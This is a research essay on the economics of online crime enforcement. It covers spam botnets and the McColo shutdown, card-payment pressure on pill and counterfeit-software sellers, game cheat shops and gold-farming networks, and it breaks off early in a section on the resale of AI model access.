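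On 27 October 2010, Grum, a network of infected computers, sent an email advertising Viagra. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced the operation behind it. The link led to a web address registered nine days earlier through a Russian company. A machine in Brazil served the shop's pages, and another in Turkey took the card details. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later the goods arrived from Chennai, India.

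Grum was a botnet, a group of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Some botnet operators send spam themselves and others rent the botnet out. Either way, the spammer is usually an affiliate, paid by commission. The shop in this case belonged to Mailien, a Russian affiliate programme. Such programmes handle the sale and delivery and typically pay pharmacy affiliates 30–40% of each sale. Ransomware operators keep a much smaller share of the proceeds than these programmes do, but they don't have to buy and ship pills.

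Very few recipients of spam buy anything. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured this by infiltrating the Storm botnet. They ran machines that relayed its orders, and changed the links in some of the emails to lead to a copy of the shop that they controlled. They found roughly one attempted purchase for every 12.5 million emails. *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) put the average order at SpamIt, a large pharmacy programme, at about $135. At a 40% commission, a spammer would therefore earn about $54 from 12.5 million emails. Response rates vary between campaigns, but with earnings this low, spammers need a nearly free way to send email.

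### Disconnecting McColo

Cutting off the botnets therefore seems an obvious remedy, and two internet companies did so in November 2008. McColo, a Californian hosting company, housed the command servers of six large botnets and had other criminal customers. Complaints about it had achieved nothing. According to *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009), the Washington Post then showed its findings about McColo to the two companies that connected it to the internet, and both disconnected it on 11 November. The infected computers still worked, but nobody could tell them what to send.

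Google (2009) recorded a 70% fall in spam. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources for email companies to block, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%, but noted that others had reported falls of 5% to 90%. It suspected that the low figures came from companies that counted only the spam that got past its lists. The lists already blocked many of the McColo botnets' computers, so these companies' counts had left out much of the botnets' spam from the start.

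Clayton's data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers fit this explanation. After the disconnection, the spam that the provider caught with a blacklist fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole. Emails to addresses that didn't exist dropped from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000.

*Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports that spam began to rise again after two weeks and took four months to return to its old level. If spam fell by 70% and then recovered steadily over four months, the disconnection prevented about 12% of a year's spam (half of 70%, for a third of a year). It did so without any police seizures, and that share is several times the 2–5% of a year's attacks that the 2022 booter seizures prevented.

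Later disconnections achieved less. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered within a month after the host 3FN went offline in 2009, and within two days after Real Host did. Security companies and governments then attacked botnets directly, including Mega-D, which had infected more than 250,000 computers. Spam fell by 12% between the last quarter of 2009 and the first quarter of 2010, but was still 6% higher than a year earlier. The year-on-year comparison is a little unfair, because in early 2009 spam was still recovering from the loss of McColo. Even so, Google concluded that spammers who lost one botnet bought, rented or built another.

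### Botnets without a central server

McColo's disconnection worked because a few servers in one place controlled the botnets. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) suggested that spammers were already changing this by building sturdier botnets that sent less, or by holding back some of their capacity to avoid exposing a new host.

Some operators went further and adopted peer-to-peer control, in which infected computers pass orders and updates to one another. Storm did this before McColo went offline, so the disconnection can't have started the trend. Waledac did the same, and *PharmaLeaks* attributes both botnets to a single operator, known as severa. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013) explain in *SoK* that operators redesigned their botnets because central servers were easy targets.

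A peer-to-peer botnet is vulnerable because each infected computer has to accept information from unfamiliar machines, and an investigator can pose as one of those machines. *SoK* describes two kinds of attack that exploit this. In enumeration, investigators ask infected computers for the addresses of others until they have mapped much of the network. In poisoning, they spread false addresses, which can cut the infected computers off from one another or direct them to a server that the investigators control.

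Peer-to-peer control made Gameover Zeus, a botnet that stole bank logins, slower and harder to take down. The source code of an older program, Zeus, leaked in May 2011. *The Lifecycle of Peer to Peer (Gameover) ZeuS* (Stone-Gross, 2012) reports that by October someone was running a private version without the central servers that Zeus had used to send instructions and collect stolen data. This version survived several attempts to redirect its computers before the FBI crippled it in May 2014 with help from universities and security companies.

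Storm was also less decentralised than it looked. Its infected computers found one another without a central server, but the operator still issued their spam instructions through a small set of machines at the top. Its affiliates also needed somewhere to send their customers.

### Buying from the spammers

*Click Trajectories* looked for the part of the spam trade with the fewest alternatives. From August to October 2010, the researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam. Most came from partners, including anti-spam companies, and the rest came from spam-sending malware that the researchers ran in their own laboratory. Software visited enough of the links to cover the web domains behind 98% of them, and grouped shops whose pages looked alike. The researchers matched these groups to 45 affiliate programmes and brands selling pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods or software. These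 sellers accounted for 38% of all links.

The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, each with a different prepaid Visa card. They bought only herbal and non-prescription products, replicas, and software they already had a licence for. The sellers' banks authorised 76 payments and completed 56, and all but seven of the completed orders arrived. The company that issued the cards gave the researchers its transaction records, which identified the bank that took each payment on the seller's behalf.

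Thirteen banks appeared in these records, but three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. Levchenko and colleagues calculated this share by weighting each programme by how much of the spam advertised it. They assumed that each programme used the same bank for all its websites, which their repeat purchases almost always confirmed.

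This figure measures a share of the spam rather than the money, so a programme that sent a lot of spam but sold little would count heavily. It also covers only Visa payments and three kinds of goods, leaving out pornography and gambling, which spammers advertised widely. But the concentration is so strong that a different weighting would have to shift the shares a great deal to change the conclusion.

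Domain registration was also concentrated. One Russian registrar, NauNet, had sold almost 40% of the advertised domains. However, there were about 900 accredited registrars, and spammers had switched quickly in the past when one of them took action. Banks willing to take such customers were much scarcer. Over four more months of test purchases, many programmes changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

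### What the hacked accounts contained

The owners of two rival Russian pharmacy businesses fell out, and hackers exposed the records of both. One business ran the GlavMed and SpamIt programmes, and the other ran RX-Promotion. *PharmaLeaks* analyses these records, which cover more than $185 million in sales. Someone could have altered the records, but the researchers had earlier made test purchases from all three programmes and found all their own orders in them, with the correct details.

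| | GlavMed | SpamIt | RX-Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could join | Open to most advertisers | By invitation | Open to most advertisers |
| Sales in the records | $81 million | $92 million | $12 million |
| Active affiliates | 1,037 | 305 | 415 |
| Median affiliate's yearly commission | $292 | $3,320 | $428 |

Most affiliates, much like most of LockBit's, earned almost nothing. The top tenth brought in 75–90% of each programme's revenue. *PharmaLeaks* calculates that stopping three to ten of the best affiliates would affect 25–40% of a programme's revenue.

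That is a reason to target the top affiliates, though they can change programmes, as one large SpamIt affiliate did when he moved to RX-Promotion in 2010. Running a famous botnet is also a poor sign that someone is a top affiliate, because botnet operators did not dominate the top earners. Rustock's operators received more than $1.9 million in commissions, but SpamIt paid severa, the operator of Storm and Waledac, only $169,000 for advertising its sites directly. He may have earned more by renting out his botnets or working for other programmes. The highest earner, with $4.6 million, advertised on the web and didn't need to send email.

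The accounts also suggest that the McColo shutdown reduced sales less than spam volumes. GlavMed and SpamIt together took $60.1 million in 2008 and $67.7 million in 2009. These yearly totals could hide a drop in sales that winter, and GlavMed relied mainly on search engines. But SpamIt, which relied on email, received a fairly steady number of orders over the two years.

Payment problems visibly hurt RX-Promotion. In May 2010 Visa complained to an Icelandic bank, which closed the accounts RX-Promotion used to sell controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers. These drugs brought in 48% of its revenue when it could process card payments for them. RX-Promotion took 12 weeks to arrange new accounts, with banks in Azerbaijan. During that time it also paid large fines and higher average commissions, and it lost money in at least one month.

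RX-Promotion had little room for such losses. It kept $1.3 million of the $7.8 million it took in between March and September 2010, a profit of about 16%. It spent $1 million on payment processing in those months, but only $180,000 on domains and servers. GlavMed and SpamIt had used 21 payment providers over the years, but three of them handled 84% of the revenue and nearly half never processed much.

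### What it costs to replace a domain, a server and a merchant account

To take card payments, a seller needs a merchant account with a bank. The bank is liable if customers demand their money back, so it holds back part of a risky seller's income as insurance. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that banks commonly withhold 10% for 90 to 180 days. If the bank closes the account, the seller may lose all the withheld money.

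Levchenko and colleagues suggest judging a takedown by the price of a replacement plus the income lost while the seller arranges it. The table is based on a hypothetical pharmacy programme that sells $1 million of goods a month, all through a single domain, server and merchant account. Like RX-Promotion between March and September 2010, it keeps about 29% of each sale after commissions, goods, shipping, card processing and other direct costs.

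| What it loses | Time to replace | Price of replacement | Lost margin on sales | Money the bank keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 1 hour | $1 | $400 | none | about $400 |
| Server | 1 day | $300 | $9,700 | none | about $10,000 |
| Merchant account | 5 days | setup fees not included | $49,000 | $300,000–600,000 | about $350,000–650,000 |

The domain and server prices and the five days come from *Click Trajectories*, which found no provider willing to open an account faster. Opening an account directly with a bank could take weeks. The hour and the day are assumptions, and are probably too long, since spammers could replace a domain within minutes.

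The gap between losing a domain and losing a merchant account is even wider than the table suggests, because RX-Promotion's spam used 10,585 domains in three months and losing one would hardly affect its sales. But some programmes spread their sales over several merchant accounts, which would reduce the damage from losing one. The operators of GlavMed and SpamIt also assumed that they might never receive the money their banks held back, so they may have treated it as an ordinary cost. Even without counting that money, losing the merchant account costs about five times as much as losing the server.

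### What happened when banks closed the accounts

*Click Trajectories* predicted that payment refusal would work, and a year later the same research group had a chance to test that prediction. In June 2011 Visa introduced stricter rules for banks that served online pharmacies and larger fines for breaking them. Brand owners began a campaign of complaints that November. They bought counterfeit goods, and the card network identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face a fine.

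For *Priceless*, the researchers attempted 676 purchases from 40 pharmacy and software programmes over two years, and 429 succeeded. Brand owners and financial companies also gave them the dates and target accounts of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

The researchers then looked at what happened after a merchant account stopped appearing in their purchases. Accounts close for many reasons, so the researchers compared accounts that had received complaints with those that hadn't.

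| Next purchase from the same programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

A complaint usually forced a programme to change banks, which is expensive, but overall it hardly changed the chance that the programme would stop taking cards altogether. Among software sellers, no further purchase succeeded after 38% of the closures that followed a complaint, compared with 18% of other closures. For pharmacies the figures were 13% and 18%, so there is no sign that complaints stopped their card sales. The software figure rests on only 16 accounts, and brand owners didn't choose their targets at random.

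One large software company complained about every programme selling counterfeits of its products and pursued each new account they opened. In late November 2011, a programme called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards, a forum member wrote that all such programmes had closed, but two survived by removing the company's software from their shops and continuing to sell counterfeits of other brands.

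However, a Latvian bank that had served some of the software sellers collapsed in the same month for unrelated reasons, which would explain why sellers suddenly needed new accounts. It doesn't explain why they still had trouble after trying 11 new banks, so the complaints probably caused most of their problems.

Pharmacies were more profitable and faced less thorough complaints, and they found ways to keep operating. Some phoned new customers or demanded identity documents to keep out investigators. Others replaced brand-name drugs with generic ones so brand owners would have less reason to complain. Many began to disguise their card sales under the wrong business category. About 10% of pharmacy payments were miscategorised in 2010, rising to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study.

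These defences also had drawbacks. After one programme began asking customers for photo identification, an affiliate complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. He may have been exaggerating, but honest customers have little reason to send a passport photo to an illegal pharmacy. Disguised accounts were also easier to close, because a bank could act as soon as it discovered the deception, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

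Google later called the payment work against pharmacies and counterfeit software a success, but it had helped fund the research and so isn't an independent judge. *Priceless* stops in mid-2012 and doesn't measure how much spam or total sales fell. It establishes that persistent complaints can make one kind of illegal trade very hard to run on cards, while occasional ones mostly raise its costs.

### Why decentralising one part can concentrate another

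Spammers could spread their activity over thousands of domains and infected computers because these were cheap. They couldn't do the same with merchant accounts, so hundreds of affiliates relied on one programme to take payments, and several programmes relied on the same bank. Moving from a central botnet to a peer-to-peer one made an affiliate's email harder to shut down, but his income still passed through that bank.

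Decentralising one layer of an operation can leave another layer as concentrated as before. It can even make that layer more concentrated, because a large firm can arrange its own payment service, while small independent spammers are more likely to need a shared one.

The banks were a good enforcement point because there were few alternatives and replacing one was slow. The banks also had a reason to act, since Visa could fine them or bar them from its network. Concentration alone doesn't make a good enforcement point. NauNet had a larger share of the domains than most banks had of the payments, but its customers could switch to another registrar for a dollar. Delivery wasn't a bottleneck either, because the test purchases came from 13 suppliers and more were easy to find.

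The results partly support the earlier prediction that servers take days or weeks to replace and payment arrangements take months. RX-Promotion needed 12 weeks to resume card sales of controlled drugs, while Real Host's customers resumed spamming in two days. McColo doesn't fit the prediction, because spam took four months to recover from the loss of that one hosting company. Six botnets depended on McColo, and their operators had apparently made few preparations for losing it, though they or others like them were better prepared the next time.

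### What cryptocurrency has changed

In the records of GlavMed and SpamIt, Visa, MasterCard and American Express account for about 96% of revenue. When programmes lost their card processing, some tried bank transfers, Western Union or cash on delivery. Counterfeit software sellers also tried PayPal and Bitcoin, reportedly without success. Their customers could easily buy from another seller who still took cards.

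Many more people know how to use Bitcoin now than in 2012, when it was obscure, but how well cryptocurrency suits a trade still depends on why the victim or customer is paying. A company whose files a ransomware gang has encrypted will learn to buy Bitcoin if it has to. An investment fraudster can persuade a victim that buying cryptocurrency is the investment. Someone who wants cheap pills or a replica watch has neither reason to use it, and a card offers a way to get the money back if nothing arrives. Sellers of pills, replicas, counterfeit software and fake antivirus programs therefore probably still depend on cards or equally familiar payment apps.

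Regular customers of a criminal service are somewhere in between, because they may tolerate some inconvenience. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that a payment intervention could limit booters' activity, although booters could turn to cryptocurrency. Criminals had also long paid one another without cards. Pharmacy programmes paid their affiliates through online money services such as WebMoney, so pressure on the card networks never directly affected those payments.

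Cryptocurrency leaves some of this concentration in place. Much of the money still passes through a few large exchanges, as many of LockBit's traced ransoms did, and an exchange can freeze an account much as a bank can. But no bank guarantees a cryptocurrency payment, so nobody holds back 10% of the seller's income for six months in case customers complain. In the worked example, that withheld money made up most of the cost of losing a merchant account. An exchange can seize only what is in a criminal's account at the time, and a careful criminal will not leave much there.

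## Game cheats and game bots: lawsuits, shop monitoring and player logs

The companies that could act against spam each saw only part of the trade. A company that runs an online game is better placed, because players' actions pass through its own servers and it can change the game's rules. This helps more against gold farmers than against sellers of cheat software. Gold farmers collect in-game money and goods, often using bots (programs that play without a human), and sell them to other players for real money. They have to produce, store and deliver their goods inside the game, where the company can watch. Cheat sellers, whose software gives players an unfair advantage such as seeing opponents through walls, do their business outside the game.

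### The shops that sell cheats

Cheat developers share code and expertise on public forums. *Playing by Unwritten Rules* examines two of these forums, which hold more than seven million posts. Players who want a finished cheat can buy one from a shop.

*Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied 80 cheat shops, most of them in Europe and North America. The shops sell subscriptions lasting from a day to three months, and typically accept cards, cryptocurrency, or services such as PayPal and Stripe. Many publish customer reviews, and most have a page showing which cheats are working and which a game company may have detected. The study found no scams or malware on the popular sites, in contrast to the complaints on the Russian crypter forum. Cheating breaks a game's terms of service but is legal in most countries, so a shop can trade openly and has a reputation to protect.

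Some shops write their own cheats. Others resell several developers' products, even for the same game, much as resellers of AI accounts offer access to several companies' models. There is too little evidence to call this a franchise. The study relied mainly on what the shops showed publicly, which doesn't reveal how a developer and a reseller split the money or whether the developer can cut the reseller off.

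Collins and colleagues estimated each shop's sales by multiplying its monthly visits by its average monthly price and by the share of visitors who buy something, usually 0.7% to 4% for online shops. Sky Cheats, for example, had 197,463 visits a month and an average price of $92.43, so it would earn between $128,000 and $730,000 a month. The estimate for all 80 shops is $12.8–73.2 million a year, from 30,000–174,000 customers a month.

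Stripe payment records from a lawsuit provide one check on these estimates. They showed that the shop Veteran Cheats had sold 5,848 cheats for the game Destiny 2 in 19 months. The researchers' method gives at most 3,699, so it may underestimate sales, although this comparison covers only one game at one shop.

*Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025) reports six months of monitoring and puts the income of the top sites at about $5 million a year. It doesn't show whether the market has grown, because its customer figure is the upper end of the 2024 estimate and its price table repeats the 2024 one. The trade was already profitable by 2011, when *Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network* cited an estimate that developers made $15,000–50,000 a month from one type of cheat for a single game.

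### Do stronger defences raise the price?

Anti-cheat software runs on the player's computer and looks for signs of cheating. It has a harder job than antivirus software because the computer's owner wants the attack to succeed, as the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* points out. Many game companies therefore run part of their anti-cheat software in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it has more control than an ordinary program.

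Collins and colleagues ran 14 tests of the defences in 11 popular shooting games in late 2023. They wrote their own test programs because buying cheats and using them against real players would have raised ethical problems. They ranked the games by how much each one blocked and how severely it punished the player. They also collected prices from 21 shops and followed the status pages of nine shops for 37 days to assess reliability. The table shows five of the games.

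| Game | Strength of anti-cheat, out of 11 | Average share of time cheats were working | Cheats monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | 1st | 50% | 17 |
| Fortnite | 2nd | 70% | 29 |
| Apex Legends | 7th | 77% | 25 |
| Counter-Strike 2 | Joint 9th | 86% | 11 |
| Battlefield 1 | 11th | 98% | 3 |

The strength of a game's defences correlated positively with the average price of its cheats (0.95, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) and negatively with their working time (−0.77). The number of players had almost no correlation with price (−0.10), so the high prices don't simply reflect demand for cheats in popular games.

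A correlation of 0.95 is very high, but it comes from only 11 games at one point in time. The mix of shops may also have inflated it. Average prices ranged from about $14 a month at one shop to $128 at another. If the cheap shops don't sell cheats for Valorant, the game's average price will be high regardless of its defences. Comparing prices for different games within the same shop would be a better test. The figures for working time come from the sellers, who have a reason to exaggerate how reliable their products are.

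Even the best defences didn't eliminate supply. The researchers found more cheats to monitor for Valorant than for Counter-Strike 2, although the Valorant cheats worked only half the time. Higher prices don't necessarily hurt sellers, because revenue stays the same if the price doubles and half the customers leave. The study didn't measure how many customers left.

Overwatch 2 ranked sixth without software in the kernel, partly because it banned accounts for lesser offences than other games and required a new phone number for each account. The phone number requirement made banned accounts more expensive to replace, just as Google had made its accounts more expensive to replace.

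Sellers usually recovered quickly. When the game The Finals received a small update, half of the monitored cheats stopped working within a day. After a larger update a few days later, five cheats went offline for between two and seven days. Some of this downtime results from routine maintenance rather than detection, because any update can move the data that a cheat looks for. Some companies now exploit this by giving each player a slightly different copy of the game, so that cheat developers can't write one simple cheat that works for every customer.

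Prices and downtime also don't account for players who change methods. Some now use a separate device that reads the game's memory from outside the operating system. Strong software defences give players a reason to switch, but they could do so only once the equipment became available. Collins and colleagues left hardware out of their price study, so it doesn't show how many customers switched to these devices.

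Other research on anti-cheat methods is even less informative about the trade. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) finds that the most rigorously tested defences are systems that analyse players' behaviour. Researchers check how well these systems identify cheaters in data kept aside for testing. These tests measure accuracy on a fixed set of players, but not whether sellers lose money or players stop cheating.

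### Suing the sellers

South Korea and China have laws against cheat software. Elsewhere, game companies usually have to sue, and most have argued that a cheat infringes copyright because it is an unauthorised adaptation of their game. Courts have not always agreed. In 1992 Nintendo lost a case about the Game Genie, a device that altered its games, because the device contained none of Nintendo's code.

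The table combines Collins and colleagues' account of later cases with the damages listed in slides from the security conference Black Hat.

| Seller and game company | Result in court | What happened to sales |
|---|---|---|
| Bossland, sued by Blizzard | A German court rejected the copyright claim; an American judge awarded about $8.5 million in 2017 after Bossland offered no defence | Bossland closed |
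| Lavi Cheats, sued by Bungie | $6.7 million | Dropped its Destiny 2 cheat but sold others |
| AimJunkies, sued by Bungie | A judge dismissed the copyright claim for lack of evidence, but Bungie won $63,000 in 2024 | Dropped its Destiny 2 cheat but sold others |
| Veteran Cheats, sued by Bungie | Bungie won in 2023 | Dropped its Destiny 2 cheat but sold others |
| Ring-1, sued by Bungie | Bungie won in 2023 | Kept selling a Destiny 2 cheat |
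| EngineOwning, sued by Activision | About $14.5 million in 2024 | Unknown; it was the busiest shop in the study in late 2023 |

The awards differ widely relative to the sellers' sales. Collins and colleagues' method puts EngineOwning's cheat sales at $0.6–3.4 million a year, so Activision's award equals between four and 25 years of sales. AimJunkies sold an estimated $19,000–110,000 a month, so the $63,000 award against it equals between two weeks and three and a half months of sales.

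A large award hurts a seller only if the game company can collect it. Bossland and EngineOwning were both German companies, so Blizzard and Activision had somebody to sue, but a foreign company with no assets in the United States can ignore an American judgment more easily than an American company can. Bossland closed after it lost, which makes it the best example of a lawsuit ending a cheat business, though the closure alone doesn't prove that its people left the cheat business.

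Bungie's cases had a narrower effect. Three of the four shops stopped selling cheats for its game, as Bungie wanted, but all four stayed in business. Two sellers of counterfeit software in the *Priceless* study had survived in the same way. Other game companies gained nothing from Bungie's cases, and may have lost a little if the shops put more effort into cheats for their games.

These shops may share a weakness with the spammers, because many of them take cards. Stripe could tell Bungie how many Destiny 2 cheats Veteran Cheats had sold, so it could presumably also have refused the shop's payments. Collins and colleagues don't describe any campaign against cheat shops like the one brand owners ran against counterfeit software, so the effect of one is unknown. Shops that already accept cryptocurrency could fall back on that if they lost card payments.

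Criminal law gives the authorities more power over a seller, if the seller is in the right country. Collins and colleagues mention a case against one of China's leading cheat sites, which had an income of at least $350,000 a month, or $4.2 million a year. That is close to the $5 million a year they later estimated for the top Western shops, so the Chinese ban did not prevent a large business from growing. However, they left Chinese and Korean shops out of their survey, so they can't show whether cheats are scarcer or more expensive there, or whether sales resumed elsewhere after the case.

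### How gold farmers divide the work

Gold farming depends on players who would rather buy the in-game money and equipment they need to progress than spend months earning them. *Crime Scene Reconstruction* (Kwon, Mohaisen and colleagues, 2016) describes three kinds of character in a farming group. Farmers repeat simple tasks to collect money and goods. Merchants sell the goods inside the game. Bankers, who don't otherwise play, hold the group's game money and sell it to players for real money.

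The researchers used trade logs from AION, a fantasy game with about 3.4 million subscribers run by the South Korean company NCSoft. The logs cover one of the game's 17 servers for three months from April 2010. One of the researchers worked for NCSoft, so the team had unusually good access but wasn't independent of the company.

Across the three months, they identified 3,725 farmers, 76 bankers and 17 merchants, so bankers were only 2% of the characters. This fits the earlier prediction that organisers would leave the visible work to others. A banker doesn't hunt monsters all day, so a system that looks for bots is unlikely to flag it. But a group might also choose this arrangement because it is convenient to keep the money in one place, and there are no logs from before the company began banning bots to show whether groups were already organised this way.

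Goods can also come from theft. *Crime Scene Re-investigation* (2017) found that thieves emptied other players' accounts and passed the goods along a chain of characters to a few collectors. They gave the goods away at each step, as farmers do.

Outside the game, some sellers operated quite openly. According to Koster's *Gold farmers form trade association* (2007), several South Korean trading companies, including ItemBay, formed an association that year to gain influence with the government. GamesRadar's *All that glitters* (2009) quotes a documentary maker who said the largest brokers bought from networks of farms with tens of thousands of workers. This sounds more like a wholesale market than a franchise, since the farms sell their output to the broker. The game logs can't show which it was because they don't record contracts or payments made outside the game.

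### Why transfers reveal a group

A bot can learn to play like a person. The group can also hire people to do the same work, and they are even harder to detect because they may not break any of the game's rules. But each farmer's earnings still have to reach somebody who can sell them, however ordinary the farmer looks. If 49 characters that otherwise have little to do with one another keep giving their money to the same character and get nothing back, the transfers reveal that they are a group.

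One such transfer proves nothing, since players also give presents to friends. *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2018) therefore looked for communities of traders in about six million transactions, rather than judging each one separately. *What Can Free Money Tell Us on the Virtual Black Market?* (Woo, Kwon and colleagues, 2011) had taken the same general approach to finding farming networks in a month of trade logs.

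Kwon and colleagues used the term "free money" for money that a player gives away for nothing. In the AION logs, 9.7% of characters took part in these transfers, which made up only 1.9% of trades but 62% of the money that changed hands. Gifts of goods were a poorer clue because ordinary players often give them too.

The researchers began with a few obvious cases and applied strict rules, which identified 555 characters. They then added characters that used nearby internet addresses and traded with the group, which raised the total to 2,811. They also measured betweenness centrality, how often a character lies on the shortest path between two others in the trading network. It was the only network measure that helped distinguish the roles, because bankers and merchants connect people who don't trade directly. A few characters with extremely high scores were customers who bought from several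 groups.

As a test, the team started again from characters that NCSoft had already banned. The method found 692 characters, of which 601 (87%) were on NCSoft's ban list. The other 91 could be innocent players or farmers the company hadn't caught. The test doesn't show how many farmers the method missed.

Some of the structure also comes from the method. The researchers discarded networks with fewer than three levels, so they would have missed a small group in which everybody farms and sells. This probably didn't distort the picture much, because most free-money transfers belonged to the larger networks. The count of 49 groups is less reliable, because the researchers separated groups by internet address, and a single organisation with workers in several cities would be counted as several.

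The income figures are doubtful too. The paper values the smallest group's assets at more than $12,000 in a month, which would mean more than $588,000 for all 49 groups. But it values all the free money in the first set of logs at only $62,526.

### Did farmers trust one another?

*Dark Gold* (Keegan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2010) compared gold farmers' trading networks with real drug trafficking. The Escapist's *Gold Farmers Mimic Behavior of Drug Dealers* identifies the drug case as Project Caviar, the Montreal network that Morselli and Petit studied. The comparison found that the two kinds of network were alike in how well connected their members were and in whether those with many contacts tended to deal with one another. According to a later paper by the same team, farmers also relied heavily on intermediaries whom the game company hadn't caught.

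That later paper, Ahmad, Keegan and colleagues' *Trust Amongst Rogues?*, measured trust more directly. In the game EverQuest II, players own virtual houses and can give other players permission to enter them or remove items. The researchers examined nine months of these permissions from 2006 on one server, where Sony had banned 151 of 12,667 accounts for gold farming. They conclude that there was "little honor among thieves". On average, a farmer exchanged permissions with 1.82 other players, of whom only 0.29 were known farmers.

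The figures don't support this well. Only about 1% of accounts belonged to known farmers, yet 16% of farmers' partners were farmers (0.29 out of 1.82), many times more than if they had picked partners at random. The paper also reports that farmers never gave permissions to anyone except their associates, but this is true by definition, because it counts anyone who exchanged permissions with a farmer as an associate.

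The more reliable finding is that most of the farmers' partners had not been caught. Some were probably farmers themselves. Either way, a ban that reaches only the known farmers leaves much of the network in place. The likeness to drug trafficking is harder to interpret, because a banned farmer loses an account while a convicted trafficker goes to prison. An abstract by the same team in SONIC's *ICWSM Presentation* warns that generalising from games to offline crime raises difficult questions.

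### What repeated bans did to the groups

NCSoft carried out ten rounds of bans in the 12 weeks that Kwon and colleagues observed. The farming groups became smaller but soon added new characters, and their total wealth fell only slightly. Some groups stopped growing for a while and started again after a large round of bans. They also changed how they traded and where they kept their money.

The groups created only about 100 new characters in any week, while the company usually banned more than 2,000. Kwon and colleagues infer that the groups had registered spare characters in advance or were using stolen accounts. But the 49 groups had 3,818 identified characters in the whole period, so the ban figures can't cover only their new members and don't clearly show how fast the groups replaced banned characters.

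Bans also harmed people outside the trade. Farmers who lost their accounts opened new ones in other people's names, which turned a breach of the game's rules into identity theft.

NCSoft later began to target only bankers. It banned far fewer characters but confiscated much more game money, because bankers hold what the farmers earn. Suppose that 49 farmers each earn $5 a week and hand their earnings to a banker every day, and that the banker sells the money once a week. Banning all 49 farmers just before they hand over a day's earnings would take about $35, while banning the banker just before the weekly sale would take $245. That $245 is money the group has already worked for, much like the income that banks withheld from pill sellers.

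The group can respond by selling more often or by using several bankers. With five bankers, one ban would take only a fifth of the money, but the group would have more accounts to manage and more transfers to hide, again trading efficiency for security. Kwon and colleagues published no figures for what happened after NCSoft changed its policy, so it isn't clear whether the groups shrank for good or only divided their savings.

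### Changing the rules of the game

A game company can also make farming less profitable without identifying any farmers. AION already had a market in which players traded through an agent and couldn't give anything away. Allowing only this kind of trade would end simple gifts of money, but it would also stop friends from helping each other. GamesRadar reports that the measures RuneScape's developer introduced against bots in 2007 also made the game worse for ordinary players.

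Farmers can adapt to such rules. *Trading Behind-the-Scene* studies a farming network that operated through a game's auction house. Trading this way takes extra work and perhaps fees, and the company can compare the price of each sale with others. But farming in an auction house doesn't prove that detection drove farmers there, because they would have to use auctions anyway if the game allowed no other way to trade.

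New devices can cause similar confusion. Precise control is awkward on a phone, so mobile game companies have automated some of the play themselves. A character that repeats the same action for hours may therefore belong to an honest customer. Transfers then become a better clue to farming than behaviour, even if farmers have changed nothing.

Prices also matter. If a game sells its own currency and the official price falls, farmers may leave because they can no longer compete. If wages rise, a group may replace its workers with bots. To isolate the effect of detection, a researcher would need to compare servers with the same rules and prices but different ban policies. Game companies control every server, so they could run such an experiment more easily than police could, but Kwon and colleagues had logs from only one server.

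A company may not want to eliminate farmers, because in a subscription game each one pays like any other customer and logs in every day. Trading across the AION server fell sharply after large rounds of bans, and Kwon and colleagues recommended targeting bankers partly because it would do less damage to the rest of the game. But farmers also cause inflation and unfair competition for ordinary players, and if enough of those players leave, the company loses more than the farmers' subscriptions bring in.

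## Measurements of the trade in access to AI models

Many sellers of AI access run a business much like gold farming. They get access to AI models through free trials, subscriptions or theft, and sell it to people who can't buy from the developer or don't want to pay the full price. The developer handles every request, just as a game company handles every trade, but often can't tell which of a reseller's customers sent a request.

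### From the account to the customer

Most of the trade is in API access. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model, and the developer charges by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The software identifies itself with a key, a secret code much like a password.

A reseller loads accounts and keys from suppliers into a relay, a program that forwards each customer's request to the developer through one of the accounts and returns the answer. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, examined five open-source relay programs. By default, none gave each customer a separate account with the developer, so the developer may see one busy customer where there are hundreds. A relay can also buy access from another relay, which puts the developer one step further from the person making the request.

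The last stage of the trade is retail sale. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, writes that the trade seems to be mostly in China. The security company SOCRadar reports that sellers there advertise on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace, take payment through WeChat and Alipay, and help customers in QQ chat groups.

Reselling access is not wrong in itself. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, and OpenRouter, which openly routes requests to many companies' models, reports 10 million users. Whether reselling is legal depends on where the access comes from.

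| Kind of resale | Source of the access | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed | An agreement with the developer | The customer, who pays for it |
| Breach of terms | Genuine accounts whose terms forbid sharing, resale or automated use | The developer, if the use is free or flat-rate |
| Fraud | Accounts opened under false identities to claim free credit, or paid for with stolen cards | The developer, a cloud company or the cardholder |
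| Theft | Keys and logins taken from paying customers, or servers left open to the internet | The victim |

One shop can draw on several of these sources at once, and its customers have no easy way to find out which.

### Who buys

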